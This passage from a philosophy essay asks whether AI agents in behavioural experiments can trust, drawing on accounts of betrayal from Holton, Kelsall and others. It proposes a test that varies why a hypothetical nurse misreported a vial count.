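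Chen claims to measure only behaviour, not what the models believe or feel. She measured reliance that depends on a partner's record, which is more than the trust games showed, because the models had something to lose within the game. People feel betrayed by a liar but usually not by someone who makes an honest mistake, and the agents never learned why their partner had failed, so the result does not meet the test for betrayal.

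A better experiment would vary the reason for the failure:

| What the nurse did | Count she reported | Vials in the refrigerator |
|---|---|---|
| She looked, but misread the labels | 12 | 2 |
| She made the number up | 12 | 2 |
| She made the number up and was right by luck | 12 | 12 |

The third case resembles one that Kelsall describes, in which a woman tells her friend's secret to someone who dies before repeating it. No harm results, but the woman has still betrayed her friend. An agent that tracked only results would treat the first two cases alike and ignore the third. An agent that could respond to betrayal would treat the second and third alike, because in both the nurse disregarded her commitment.

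A good predictor would also treat these two cases alike, since someone who makes up numbers will probably be wrong in future. To rule out this explanation, suppose the nurse retires the next day and will never count for the clinic again, so the agent has nothing left to predict about her. If it still told her that she should have looked, and an apology or a good excuse changed how it dealt with her on her last day, its response would be about what she had done, not what she would do next. The agent might have learned to write such things from human complaints, so the experimenter should also check whether the response affects what it does. People, for instance, sometimes give up money to punish someone who has cheated.

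If the agent passes, a functionalist about trust could say that it has a state that plays the functional role of feeling betrayed, and that this is enough for trust. Holton's account seems to require more, because it includes a readiness to *feel* betrayed. If feeling implies conscious experience, the agent would need to be capable of conscious experience to trust, as it would to believe on Schwitzgebel's full account of belief.

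Trust probably doesn't require much feeling, though. If someone whose emotions had been flat since a brain injury calmly told a friend, "You lied to me, and I won't tell you anything private again," we would hardly conclude that she had never trusted him. Holton himself placed less weight on betrayal in later work with Domenicucci. Kelsall thinks that relying on someone's commitment exposes us to betrayal, whereas trust only disposes us to rely in this way. So on his account the agent could trust the nurse even if it could never feel betrayed by her.

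A structuralist can reply that the woman with the injury still has a human brain, and that she learned what betrayal was when she could feel it. On this view, the agent's complaint would copy a human response without the process that produces it in people. This leaves open whether that process must include emotion, and the structuralist can't settle the question by pointing out that human trust usually involves emotion.
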